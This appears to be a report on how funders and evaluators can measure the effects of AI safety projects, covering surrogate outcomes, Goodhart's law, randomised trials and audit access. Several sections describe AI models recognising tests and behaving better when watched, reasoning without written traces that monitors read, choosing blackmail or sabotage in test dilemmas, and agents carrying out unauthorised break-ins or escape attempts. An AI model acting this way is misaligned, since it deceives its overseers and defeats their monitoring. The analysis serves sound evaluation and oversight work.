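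Even organisations with far more data struggle to learn a good surrogate index. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, but many have too few relevant long-running ones to learn a good index from experiments alone. The participants also agreed that an index works well only for similar kinds of experiment and can go out of date. An index based on the chatbots of 2024 might predict poorly for the agents of 2028, which would violate the third assumption.

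*AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) argues that many AI risks have not appeared yet but could do so quickly. If researchers wait until they have the data to understand these risks well, the risk of catastrophe may already be too high.

Evaluators could still test shorter links in the results chain, such as whether companies that limit access to model weights do better against trial break-ins six months later. Athey and colleagues recommend building a "library" of indices that have worked in several studies, and evaluators could start one for AI safety with links like this. The library would not show whether fewer successful break-ins mean a lower chance of catastrophe.

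### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress these beats would save lives. It randomly assigned only patients whose irregular heartbeats had already been suppressed by one of the drugs, so the early signal was good for all of them. Researchers stopped giving two of the drugs because too many patients were dying (*Preliminary report*, 1989). By the final count, 63 of 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

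The irregular beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it. Comparing each patient's heartbeat before and after treatment would have made the drugs look very effective. Researchers discovered the harm because they had a placebo group and counted deaths.

The equivalent for AI would be a safety practice that suppresses a warning sign while making serious harm more likely. Suppose a developer trains a model until it no longer deceives anyone in tests. Its scores improve whether it has become more honest or has only learned to recognise tests, and the developer may respond by giving it more access and watching it less closely. If the model has only learned to recognise tests, the training has made serious harm more likely, even though nobody tried to game the test.

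There is no known case of this on the scale of CAST. GPT-6 Astra was harder to jailbreak but more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations. Nothing suggests that the better safeguards caused the attacks, but a funder who used jailbreak resistance as the only surrogate for safety would have missed them.

CAST also doesn't show that early signals usually point the wrong way. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended the trial's findings to patients it never studied. Most participants in the workshop on online platforms thought that an effect rarely changes direction over time, but Sigerson and colleagues describe a case where one did. In an experiment, Facebook ranked posts for some users with fewer measures of quality, including one against clickbait. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two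 years they were less active.

### From adoption to lower risk

A project's estimated effect can depend heavily on a surrogate that nobody has tested. Suppose a project raises the chance that a company adopts a safety practice by 20 percentage points, and adoption lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident by two percentage points. The project's expected effect is then to lower that yearly chance by 0.2 × 2, or 0.4 percentage points.

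The evaluator may have good evidence for the 20 points from interviews and drafts, but the two points are often a guess. If the true value of the second figure could be anything from zero to five points, the project's effect is between zero and one point. More interviews about why the company adopted the practice will not narrow that range, because the calculation already treats the 20 points as exact.

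In reality the evaluator would be unsure about adoption too. The table compares two ways of spending money on better evidence.

| What the evaluator has | Rise in chance of adoption | Fall in yearly risk if adopted | Project's effect on yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough estimates of both | 15 to 25 points | 0 to 5 points | 0 to 1.25 points |
| Exact figure for adoption | 20 points | 0 to 5 points | 0 to 1 point |
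| Better evidence about the practice | 15 to 25 points | 1 to 3 points | 0.15 to 0.75 points |

Knowing adoption exactly would narrow the range by only a fifth, and the project might still have achieved nothing. Better but still imperfect evidence about whether the practice works would cut the range by about half and rule out zero effect. Evaluators tend to study adoption because it is easier, but in this example they should spend the next dollar on testing the practice.

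The range could also include harm. A practice might create false confidence, for example, and if adopting it raised the yearly risk by one point, the project would raise that risk by 0.2 points. A campaign twice as good at persuading companies would then do twice as much harm. The calculation also assumes that the practice works as well for companies that needed persuading as for those that wanted it anyway, which raises the same doubt as Prentice's condition.

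### Effects that come late

Some projects look like failures after two years because most of their benefits come later. A programme that trains 20 people to do AI safety research might spend a year on recruitment and teaching, and its graduates might spend another year finding jobs and learning from senior colleagues. They would do their first important work in the third or fourth year. An evaluator at the two-year mark could count graduates and jobs, but could not yet measure what their research achieved.

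Institutions also take time. In 2024 AISI still struggled to get some models before release, but a year later it was sending OpenAI detailed reports of weaknesses. A funder who gave up after the first year would have missed those reports. Laws such as SB 53 also have delays.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented weeks of work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who switched to safety, and growth picked up after the Hugging Face breach. If a training programme in 2023 had prepared some of those researchers, part of its effect would have come three years later, when the company suddenly wanted more safety researchers.

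### Effects that fade

Other projects help most early on. A monitor that catches misbehavior in today's agents may miss it in more capable ones, and a test becomes useless for comparing models once they all pass it.

METR tracks how fast models are improving by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software work. If the trend held for two years, the time horizon would double about 6.7 times, growing roughly 100-fold from 27 hours now to about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

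In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied some of METR's assumptions and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent error in either direction could still put two-year growth anywhere from about 67-fold to 170-fold. The trend has also changed. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023, which implies growth of only about 48-fold in two years.

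Work inside companies may be changing more slowly than METR's measure suggests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that extrapolations of this measure greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded in October on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the share in March. But those tasks were far shorter than 27 hours. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. A hundredfold increase in METR's measure would therefore not mean AI had become a hundred times more useful or dangerous.

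Even so, the trend is a serious problem for anyone who builds safety tests. If it continues, in about a year new models will be able to complete tests whose tasks are ten times longer than current models can manage. METR's updated set of tasks, released in January 2026, already had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not complete. Replacement tasks also become more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million.

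Improving models also distort before-and-after comparisons. Suppose agents cause one serious incident for every 100,000 hours of work, measured by how long the work would take a human, and a typical run covers one hour. A developer then installs a safeguard that halves the hourly rate. Two years later, a typical run covers 100 hours, so there is one incident in every 2,000 runs, compared with one in 100,000 before. The safeguard worked as intended, but incidents per run are 50 times more common than before, rather than the 100 times they would have been without it.

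In this example, counting hours instead of runs would solve the problem. In practice, more capable agents might also do more damage in an hour or find ways around the safeguard. The error can also go the other way. If developers made their models better behaved for other reasons, a useless safeguard would appear to work. Testing the same model with the safeguard on and off is fairer, but it doesn't show how long the benefit will last.

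### Should funders favour quick feedback?

A two-year evaluation tends to undervalue training programmes and overvalue safeguards that will soon be obsolete. A funder who ranks projects by their two-year results will therefore tend to fund too many of these safeguards and too little training.

Urgency is the main reason to accept that bias. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a deadly disaster or the overthrow of a government within six months. A researcher who becomes productive in 2030 would be too late to help prevent that. But the article calls such an early date an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks, most of whom think a few years is more likely.

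Slow projects keep much of their value on less extreme forecasts. The median forecast in the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders was a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2030. On that forecast, a project that pays off at the end of 2029 has roughly a three-in-four chance of being in time. Even if it would be worthless after AGI, it needs to be only about a third more valuable than a project that pays off immediately to have the same expected value. The respondents might give earlier dates now, after the autumn's rapid progress. If the chance of being in time fell to one half, the slow project would have to be twice as valuable.

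Quick feedback also lets a funder stop bad projects and expand good ones. Suppose a funder backs ten equally expensive projects for two years, and half of them work. Without feedback, the funder gets 120 months of successful work (5 × 24). If a perfect signal after six months shows which projects work, the funder can move all the money to those, and the total rises to 210 months (5 × 6 + 10 × 18).

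Much of that gain disappears if the signal is poor. If it is right about each project only 60 percent of the time, three of the five projects that pass will work, and the total is 138 months. That is still better than 120, but a slow project whose benefits were only a quarter larger would do better.

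## What happens when the indicator becomes the target?

The figure of 138 months assumes that the six-month signal is still right 60 percent of the time once staff know their project's funding depends on it. Staff at a failing project have the most to gain from making the signal look good. If their efforts reduced its accuracy to 50 percent, the funder would get 120 months of successful work, the same as with no signal. At 40 percent, the funder would get 102 months, fewer than if it had ignored the signal.

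Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. People usually quote a shorter version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

### Four ways an indicator can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways an indicator can fail when it becomes the target. In the regressional variant, the indicator reflects luck as well as quality, so picking the top scorer selects partly for luck. If a developer tries 20 safeguards and keeps the one with the best test result, that safeguard will probably do less well in use than it did in the test.

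The extremal variant occurs when an indicator works over the usual range but fails at the extremes. For example, developers check their models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Finding few suspicious passages is a good sign if the model writes its reasoning down, but a developer that keeps selecting the model with the fewest may end up with one that reasons without writing it down. This is becoming a practical worry, since Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

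In the causal variant, the people using the indicator themselves break its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains students in test-taking skills, which makes the scores a weaker measure of what the students know. A developer does something similar if it trains a model on cases like those in its safety test.

The adversarial variant involves other people with their own aims. For example, if evaluators count published safety frameworks, a company can publish one that commits it to nothing. The other three variants don't need an opponent, so an evaluator who trusts everyone involved still has to worry about them.

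### A small model of gaming

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a company's safety score *S* is its true quality *Q* plus noise *N*, which covers luck, scorers' mistakes and anything else unrelated to quality. Measure everything from the average, and let *Q* and *N* be independent and normally distributed, each with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The best estimate of quality is then

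E[Q | S] = S × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(N))

Half the variation in scores comes from quality, so a company that scores 3 above average is probably only 1.5 above average in quality. If companies start to game the score, some much more than others, the noise variance might rise from 1 to 4. Only a fifth of the variation would then come from quality, and a company with the same score would probably be only 0.6 above average in quality.

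The chance that this company is actually worse than average rises from about 2 percent to 25 percent. Gaming would also raise the share of companies scoring 3 or more from about 2 percent to about 9 percent, so a funder would see more high scores, though each would be weaker evidence that a company is good.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional variant the easiest to correct for, because an evaluator can use this kind of formula to discount high scores. But she has to know how large the noise is, and companies don't disclose how much they game the indicator. If she still assumed a noise variance of 1, her estimate of the company's quality would be two and a half times the correct one.

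The model is also optimistic, because in it a higher score always implies at least somewhat higher quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the score and the goal differ by an extreme amount. When such differences are common enough, raising the score can become useless for the goal, or even harmful.

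### Training a model on its own test

The best direct evidence from AI safety concerns a test in which Anthropic placed its own models in fictional dilemmas where they could achieve their goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The test is used as a measure, but Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers".

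In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 records in which the model had resisted the temptation. Next, they instructed the model to think about things like honesty and established rules so that it would produce better examples, and removed the instruction before training. Finally, they tried examples in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

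| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Misaligned actions on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behaviour in test-like dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

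The models in the last two rows have the same test score, but they differed on a separate automated audit that Anthropic ran, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

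The same thing seems to have happened with a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training.

Broad training isn't enough by itself. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave), the misalignment rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. The audit is also Anthropic's own and can't cover everything. The team ran most of its experiments on small and medium-sized models.

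Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' result that good behaviour can carry over from one setting to another if the training data are right. Anthropic evidently can't yet rely on that happening.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers more hopeful evidence. AI agents looked for training methods that would raise scores on several public safety tests at once without making a model much less capable. They worked on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Although the agents were trying to raise test scores, their best methods also worked on a test they had not used, in longer audits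 and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So making an indicator the target doesn't always ruin it. These were familiar problems with established tests, though, and funders also worry about failures that nobody has written a test for.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

A safety score can also improve without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. They calculated an ability score for each of several dozen models from ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely these scores correlated with the models' results on safety tests.

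Scores on about half the safety tests correlated closely with models' ability. The correlation was 81 percent for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and 82 percent for a test of moral knowledge. The maths sections of America's two main college entrance exams also have a correlation of about 81 percent. But more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. They were also more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

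This matters for a two-year evaluation because models will become more capable in that time anyway. A project that uses TruthfulQA as its indicator will probably appear to succeed even if it does nothing. A property that correlates closely with capability can still be valuable, since people benefit from more accurate models whatever the cause, but a safety project needs other evidence before it can claim credit for the improvement. Ren and colleagues also point out that a weak correlation doesn't make a test good.

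Later work supports parts of this account. AISI found that resistance to attack depends little on general ability, which fits the earlier result on jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by comparing each model before and after safety training and also checking its general ability. Ren and colleagues had recommended the stronger step of building the control for ability into the test itself, because researchers tend to ignore rules about how to use a popular test.

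### Models that recognise a test

More capable models may also score better because they can tell they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple statistical probe picked out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed results. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. But Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models mention that they are in a test, their behaviour changes little.

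According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Training on similar dilemmas may also have contributed, and we can't separate the two explanations using its score alone.

In an invented example, two models each misbehave in 10 percent of real cases but never when they recognise a test. The older model recognises one test in five, so it misbehaves in 8 percent of all tests. The newer one recognises four in five, so it misbehaves in 2 percent. Measured misbehaviour has fallen by three quarters, but users are no safer.

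Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports on models that often reason about how someone is testing them, which the company calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, and OpenAI concludes that the tests remained useful for comparing them.

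When models recognise that they are being tested, the results contain an error of unknown size and direction. This error may change with each new model, which makes before-and-after comparisons especially unreliable. Making tests more realistic helps, but OpenAI warns that a test that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

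### Frameworks written for the rubric

People can also recognise when they are being tested, and they often know the scoring criteria in advance. A company could hire a consultant to write a safety framework that covers all 65 of SaferAI's criteria, even if its engineers never read it. SB 53's fines also give companies an incentive to promise little.

In a list of criticisms that thezvi discusses, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI accuses Anthropic of being the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its responsible scaling policy, with nothing binding on the models it uses internally. If he is right, an evaluator who counted frameworks would have recorded an extra one and missed that it was weaker.

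Auditors can make this less rewarding by checking something the published rubric does not mention. They might choose three recent models, ask for the test logs and messages behind each decision to release, and interview the engineers who applied the policy. A well-written document would not help a company much in such a check. But auditors need access to the records and staff, companies learn what auditors look for, and results become harder to compare if the questions change every year.

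Access still depends largely on the companies. In September 2026 six of them signed a voluntary one-page White House accord that asked for internal controls, audits and board oversight. Vishal Mathur's *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* (2026) reports that critics called it grading your own homework. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but has since called for compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees (Barkha Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). OpenAI has agreed to at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Evaluators who work inside a company for months may see much more than visitors, but they may also come to share their colleagues' assumptions.

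Companies still judge many of their own goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 Anthropic set out to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but it had said in advance how it would judge success, and the outsiders' findings gave it something to beat. A company could make such a goal easier to meet by offering smaller rewards and attracting weaker competitors. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but an auditor could check who took part and what they earned.

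### Incident counts that reward silence

A funder who rewards companies for having few incidents gives them a motive to underreport, on top of the reporting problems that already distort the totals. How a company describes an incident can also affect the count. Calvin also charges that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this explanation. Anyone who relied on the letter to count only cases of misalignment would have left those break-ins out.

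One remedy is for evaluators to reward prompt, complete reports and judge a company more harshly for an incident that someone else uncovers. The credit should be for the reporting alone, since otherwise the company with the most accidents would have the most chances to earn it. Companies could also publish dozens of trivial reports to hide an important one among them.

Giving companies credit for reporting incidents works better if hiding them is risky. Random inspections are meant to create that risk. Inspectors choose which test runs to examine and read the full records. If they have a one-in-ten chance of finding a concealed incident, the company still gains on average by hiding it unless the penalty for getting caught is more than ten times the loss from reporting it.

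Random samples are also poor at finding rare events. If a kind of misbehaviour occurs in one run in 10,000, a sample of 300 runs has a 3 percent chance of including a case. Random inspection could show that a company routinely ignores its own rules, but it would probably miss a single serious escape.

### Grantees who report what funders count

Grantees have less power than frontier developers, but they are also tempted to game indicators. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one source of safetywashing, because researchers can win money by describing work on general capabilities as safety research. A group can split one result into three papers if its funder counts papers, and a campaign whose funder counts meetings with legislators can hold more meetings, including with legislators who already agree with it.

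Funders can guard against gaming by using several unrelated indicators. To assess a research group, they might ask whether another team has repeated its main result, whether any developer uses that result, and whether a critic of the group thinks it is correct. A group would find it hard to game all three in the same way.

The noise model shows why the indicators' errors need to be unrelated. Suppose a funder averages four scores, each with a noise variance of 4. If their errors are independent, the average has a noise variance of 1, and an average score of 3 again implies a quality of 1.5. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the same average implies a quality below 0.9. If all four scores come from the grantee's own annual report and are wrong in the same way, it implies 0.6, the same as a single score of 3 would.

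Indicators can be less independent than they look. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observations from real use and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. It also uses new models to replay real conversations, which makes its tests more natural, but a simulated tool response can still reveal to the model that the situation is artificial. The replays and the fixed tests can therefore both be wrong for the same reason.

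Unrelated indicators also take time and money to collect. Checking three or four of them might be worthwhile for a grant of several million dollars, but for one the size of Manifund's $7,200 grant to Rob Long, it could easily cost more than the project.

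## How can a project be set up so that its effect can be checked?

Even for a $7,200 grant, one way to guard against gaming is for the funder and the grantee to write down, before anyone spends the money, what would count as success and what would make them stop. This takes an afternoon. It is much harder to do honestly two years later, when both know how the project turned out and would like it to have worked.

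### What to fix in advance

The funder and grantee need to settle five things. The example below uses a hypothetical project to build a monitor that stops AI agents from reaching the internet during safety tests.

| To settle | Too loose | Possible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Safer testing | Share of staged escape attempts that the monitor stops within a minute |
| Baseline | Current practice | Share that the company's existing controls stop in the month before installation |
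| Size of change that counts | A clear improvement | From 60 percent to at least 85 percent |
| Dates for checking | Regular reviews | Three and 12 months after installation |
| Result that ends the project | Lack of progress | Below 70 percent at three months |

The baseline is the hardest of these to measure later, because by the time the monitor is running, the company may have replaced the models, the network and the old controls. Naming one main outcome in advance also helps, because a useless project can look good on one of ten indicators by luck.

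The second date is there because safeguards can lapse, as the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers showed. The stopping result is probably the most awkward to discuss because people's jobs may depend on it. It is best to agree on it before there are any results to defend.

### A trial with 153 novices

Experiments are feasible when there are many people, test runs or software faults to assign at random. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran one to test whether AI models help novices do biology laboratory work that someone could misuse, a question that matters for many safeguards.

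*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks on the same five tasks without guidance. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

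The researchers had registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome in advance. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. The researchers relaxed the standard for one task after the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either side.

The result leaves open whether AI made a difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate, and the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would succeed, but the tasks were far harder than expected. If the internet group's true rate is 6.6 percent, a trial needs roughly 320 people in each group for an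 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the baseline success rate accurately.

They had also asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, to forecast the result. The forecasts were 12 percent for the internet group and 27 percent for the AI group. Without these forecasts, anyone could easily have said afterwards that they had expected little effect. METR, which published lessons from the trial in February 2026, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

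The trial tested the models and not a safeguard, because participants used versions with the safety classifiers switched off. To test the classifiers, researchers would need to add a third group using the same models with the classifiers on, then compare the two AI groups. The 2025 result suggests that the difference might be small, at least for those people, tasks and models, because classifiers can't lower novices' success much if unprotected models barely raise it. Classifiers could still be worth building early, since they take months to develop and later models may help novices more.

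Even a trial with three groups could not show how many people would try to misuse a model, or how much AI would help a team of experts. It would also provide little evidence about determined attackers, because paid volunteers in a supervised laboratory have no reason to spend weeks looking for a jailbreak.

### What such trials cost

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. METR argues that finding people who can run such a study well is a bigger obstacle than money. It estimates that two well-known biology benchmarks cost about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Studies can cost less if participants do no laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on written, multiple-choice and programming tasks, but Hong and colleagues' result suggests that help with such tasks may not carry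 over to practical work.

Time is a bigger problem, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. METR therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, covering several models at once, with quicker tests for each release in between. This would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, and a company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them.

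*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running studies of how AI changes human performance. It found that the usual assumptions of a randomised trial are harder to meet in such studies. A developer may update a model halfway through, people in the comparison group may use AI anyway, and participants get better at using it. Active Site's study had some of these problems. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28, and four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI. One remedy in the paper is to keep the same version of the model throughout the study.

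A comparison group that no longer wants to take part is harder to fix. When METR (2026) repeated an experiment on whether AI speeds up programmers, some programmers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI, which skewed the selection of tasks. One said working the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. Experiments on safeguards could run into the same difficulty. Once a company's engineers think a safeguard is essential, they will not switch it off for half their test runs, so the best time to run the experiment is before they have made up their minds.

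### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR needed Anthropic's own records to estimate how much AI is speeding up research at the company, which a randomised trial of novices cannot show. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and that METR took no payment. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and about 15 interviews.

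METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so the access seems to have changed their minds.

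It also let METR judge that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the speed-up. Brinsa reports that METR considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two".

But readers cannot check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's report of about 100 pages. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The risk of helping other developers go faster is a serious reason to redact, but it could also be an excuse for withholding embarrassing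 evidence, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is being used that way.

A project leaves less room for dispute if it sets its threshold in advance and also names the index, the baseline period and the models to include. Anthropic had set its threshold in advance, but people still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly due to AI. METR's main index gave a speed-up of 1.9, other analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a filing that week that it "may imminently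 meet" it, and on 10 November it announced that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

Staff opinion was also inconclusive. In informal polls in October, employees estimated their own speed-up at up to 12 times, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR had criticised an earlier staff survey at Anthropic for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

The terms of access are worth negotiating before the work begins. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement from October under which six METR employees have office space and access to many internal systems at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted. A funder could go further and make a developer agree, before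 anyone has seen the results, to publish certain figures whatever they turn out to be. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers, which is harder for a funder to change.

### When nobody can run a full experiment

A programme that cannot take everyone at once can choose by lottery who starts first. Paskov and colleagues include such phased rollouts among their remedies. Suppose six developers agree to join, and a lottery picks three to start nine months before the others. There are 20 possible sets of three, so if the programme does nothing, the early three have a one-in-20 chance of showing the three largest improvements. That result would be respectable evidence from six companies, but one bad year at one early company could prevent it. The late companies might also start to improve as soon as they sign up, which would hide part of the effect.

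If companies choose whether to adopt a practice, an evaluator can compare how much adopters and non-adopters changed. Suppose adopters used to catch 40 percent of staged incidents and now catch 70 percent, while non-adopters went from 35 to 55 percent. Adopters gained 30 percentage points and non-adopters gained 20, so the estimated effect is 10 points. This assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the practice. Companies that volunteer for a safety practice may well have been improving faster already, so the evaluator should first check whether the two groups improved at the same rate over several earlier periods.

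Recorded forecasts can stand in for a missing comparison group, though they are better at showing who was surprised than at measuring an effect. Before the project starts, the evaluator asks forecasters what will happen with it and without it, then compares the real result with their forecast for a world without it. This comparison can be badly misleading. If the Active Site trial had had no internet group, an evaluator might have compared the AI group's 5.2 percent with the forecast of 12 percent and concluded that AI more than halved novices' chances.

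An independent review after an incident can at least establish what happened. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face breach, but the investigation was described in its title as "brief", and by then OpenAI could set the terms. A project can avoid this by getting companies to sign an access agreement at the start, when they still hope to look good.

### A two-year plan for incident reporting

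For example, a non-profit might run a confidential reporting office for six frontier developers. The developers would report incidents and near misses involving their AI agents, and the office would warn the other members so that they could fix the same fault. The aim would be to reduce serious incidents, but these are too rare to compare over two years, so the evaluator would measure the steps that should lead to that reduction.

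The evaluator measures the baseline in the first three months, while the office hires staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents, and that its monitoring sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. At a company with records like these, the evaluator could read 100 randomly chosen cases and count how many meet the office's definition of an incident. She would also record the number of agent decisions, so that she doesn't mistake increased use for increased danger.

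She also plants invented records of an agent breaking its rules, which a trusted employee slips into the logs without telling the monitoring team. She includes harmless look-alikes so that a company cannot do well by reporting everything. Three companies, chosen by lottery, then join in month four, and the rest join after month 12.

| Month | What the evaluator measures | Rival explanation it tests | Result needed to continue |
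|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | New reports detailed enough for an outside engineer to act on | Companies only send what they already publish | Five such reports from at least two of the three early companies, and access to all six |
| 12 | Share of planted cases that companies detect and report within ten days | Everyone improved because of a scandal, a new law or better tools | Early companies gain at least 20 points more than late ones since the baseline |
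| 24 | Share of minor faults that companies fix within 30 days, with and without a warning | Companies would have found and fixed the faults anyway | Warnings raise the share by at least 20 points |

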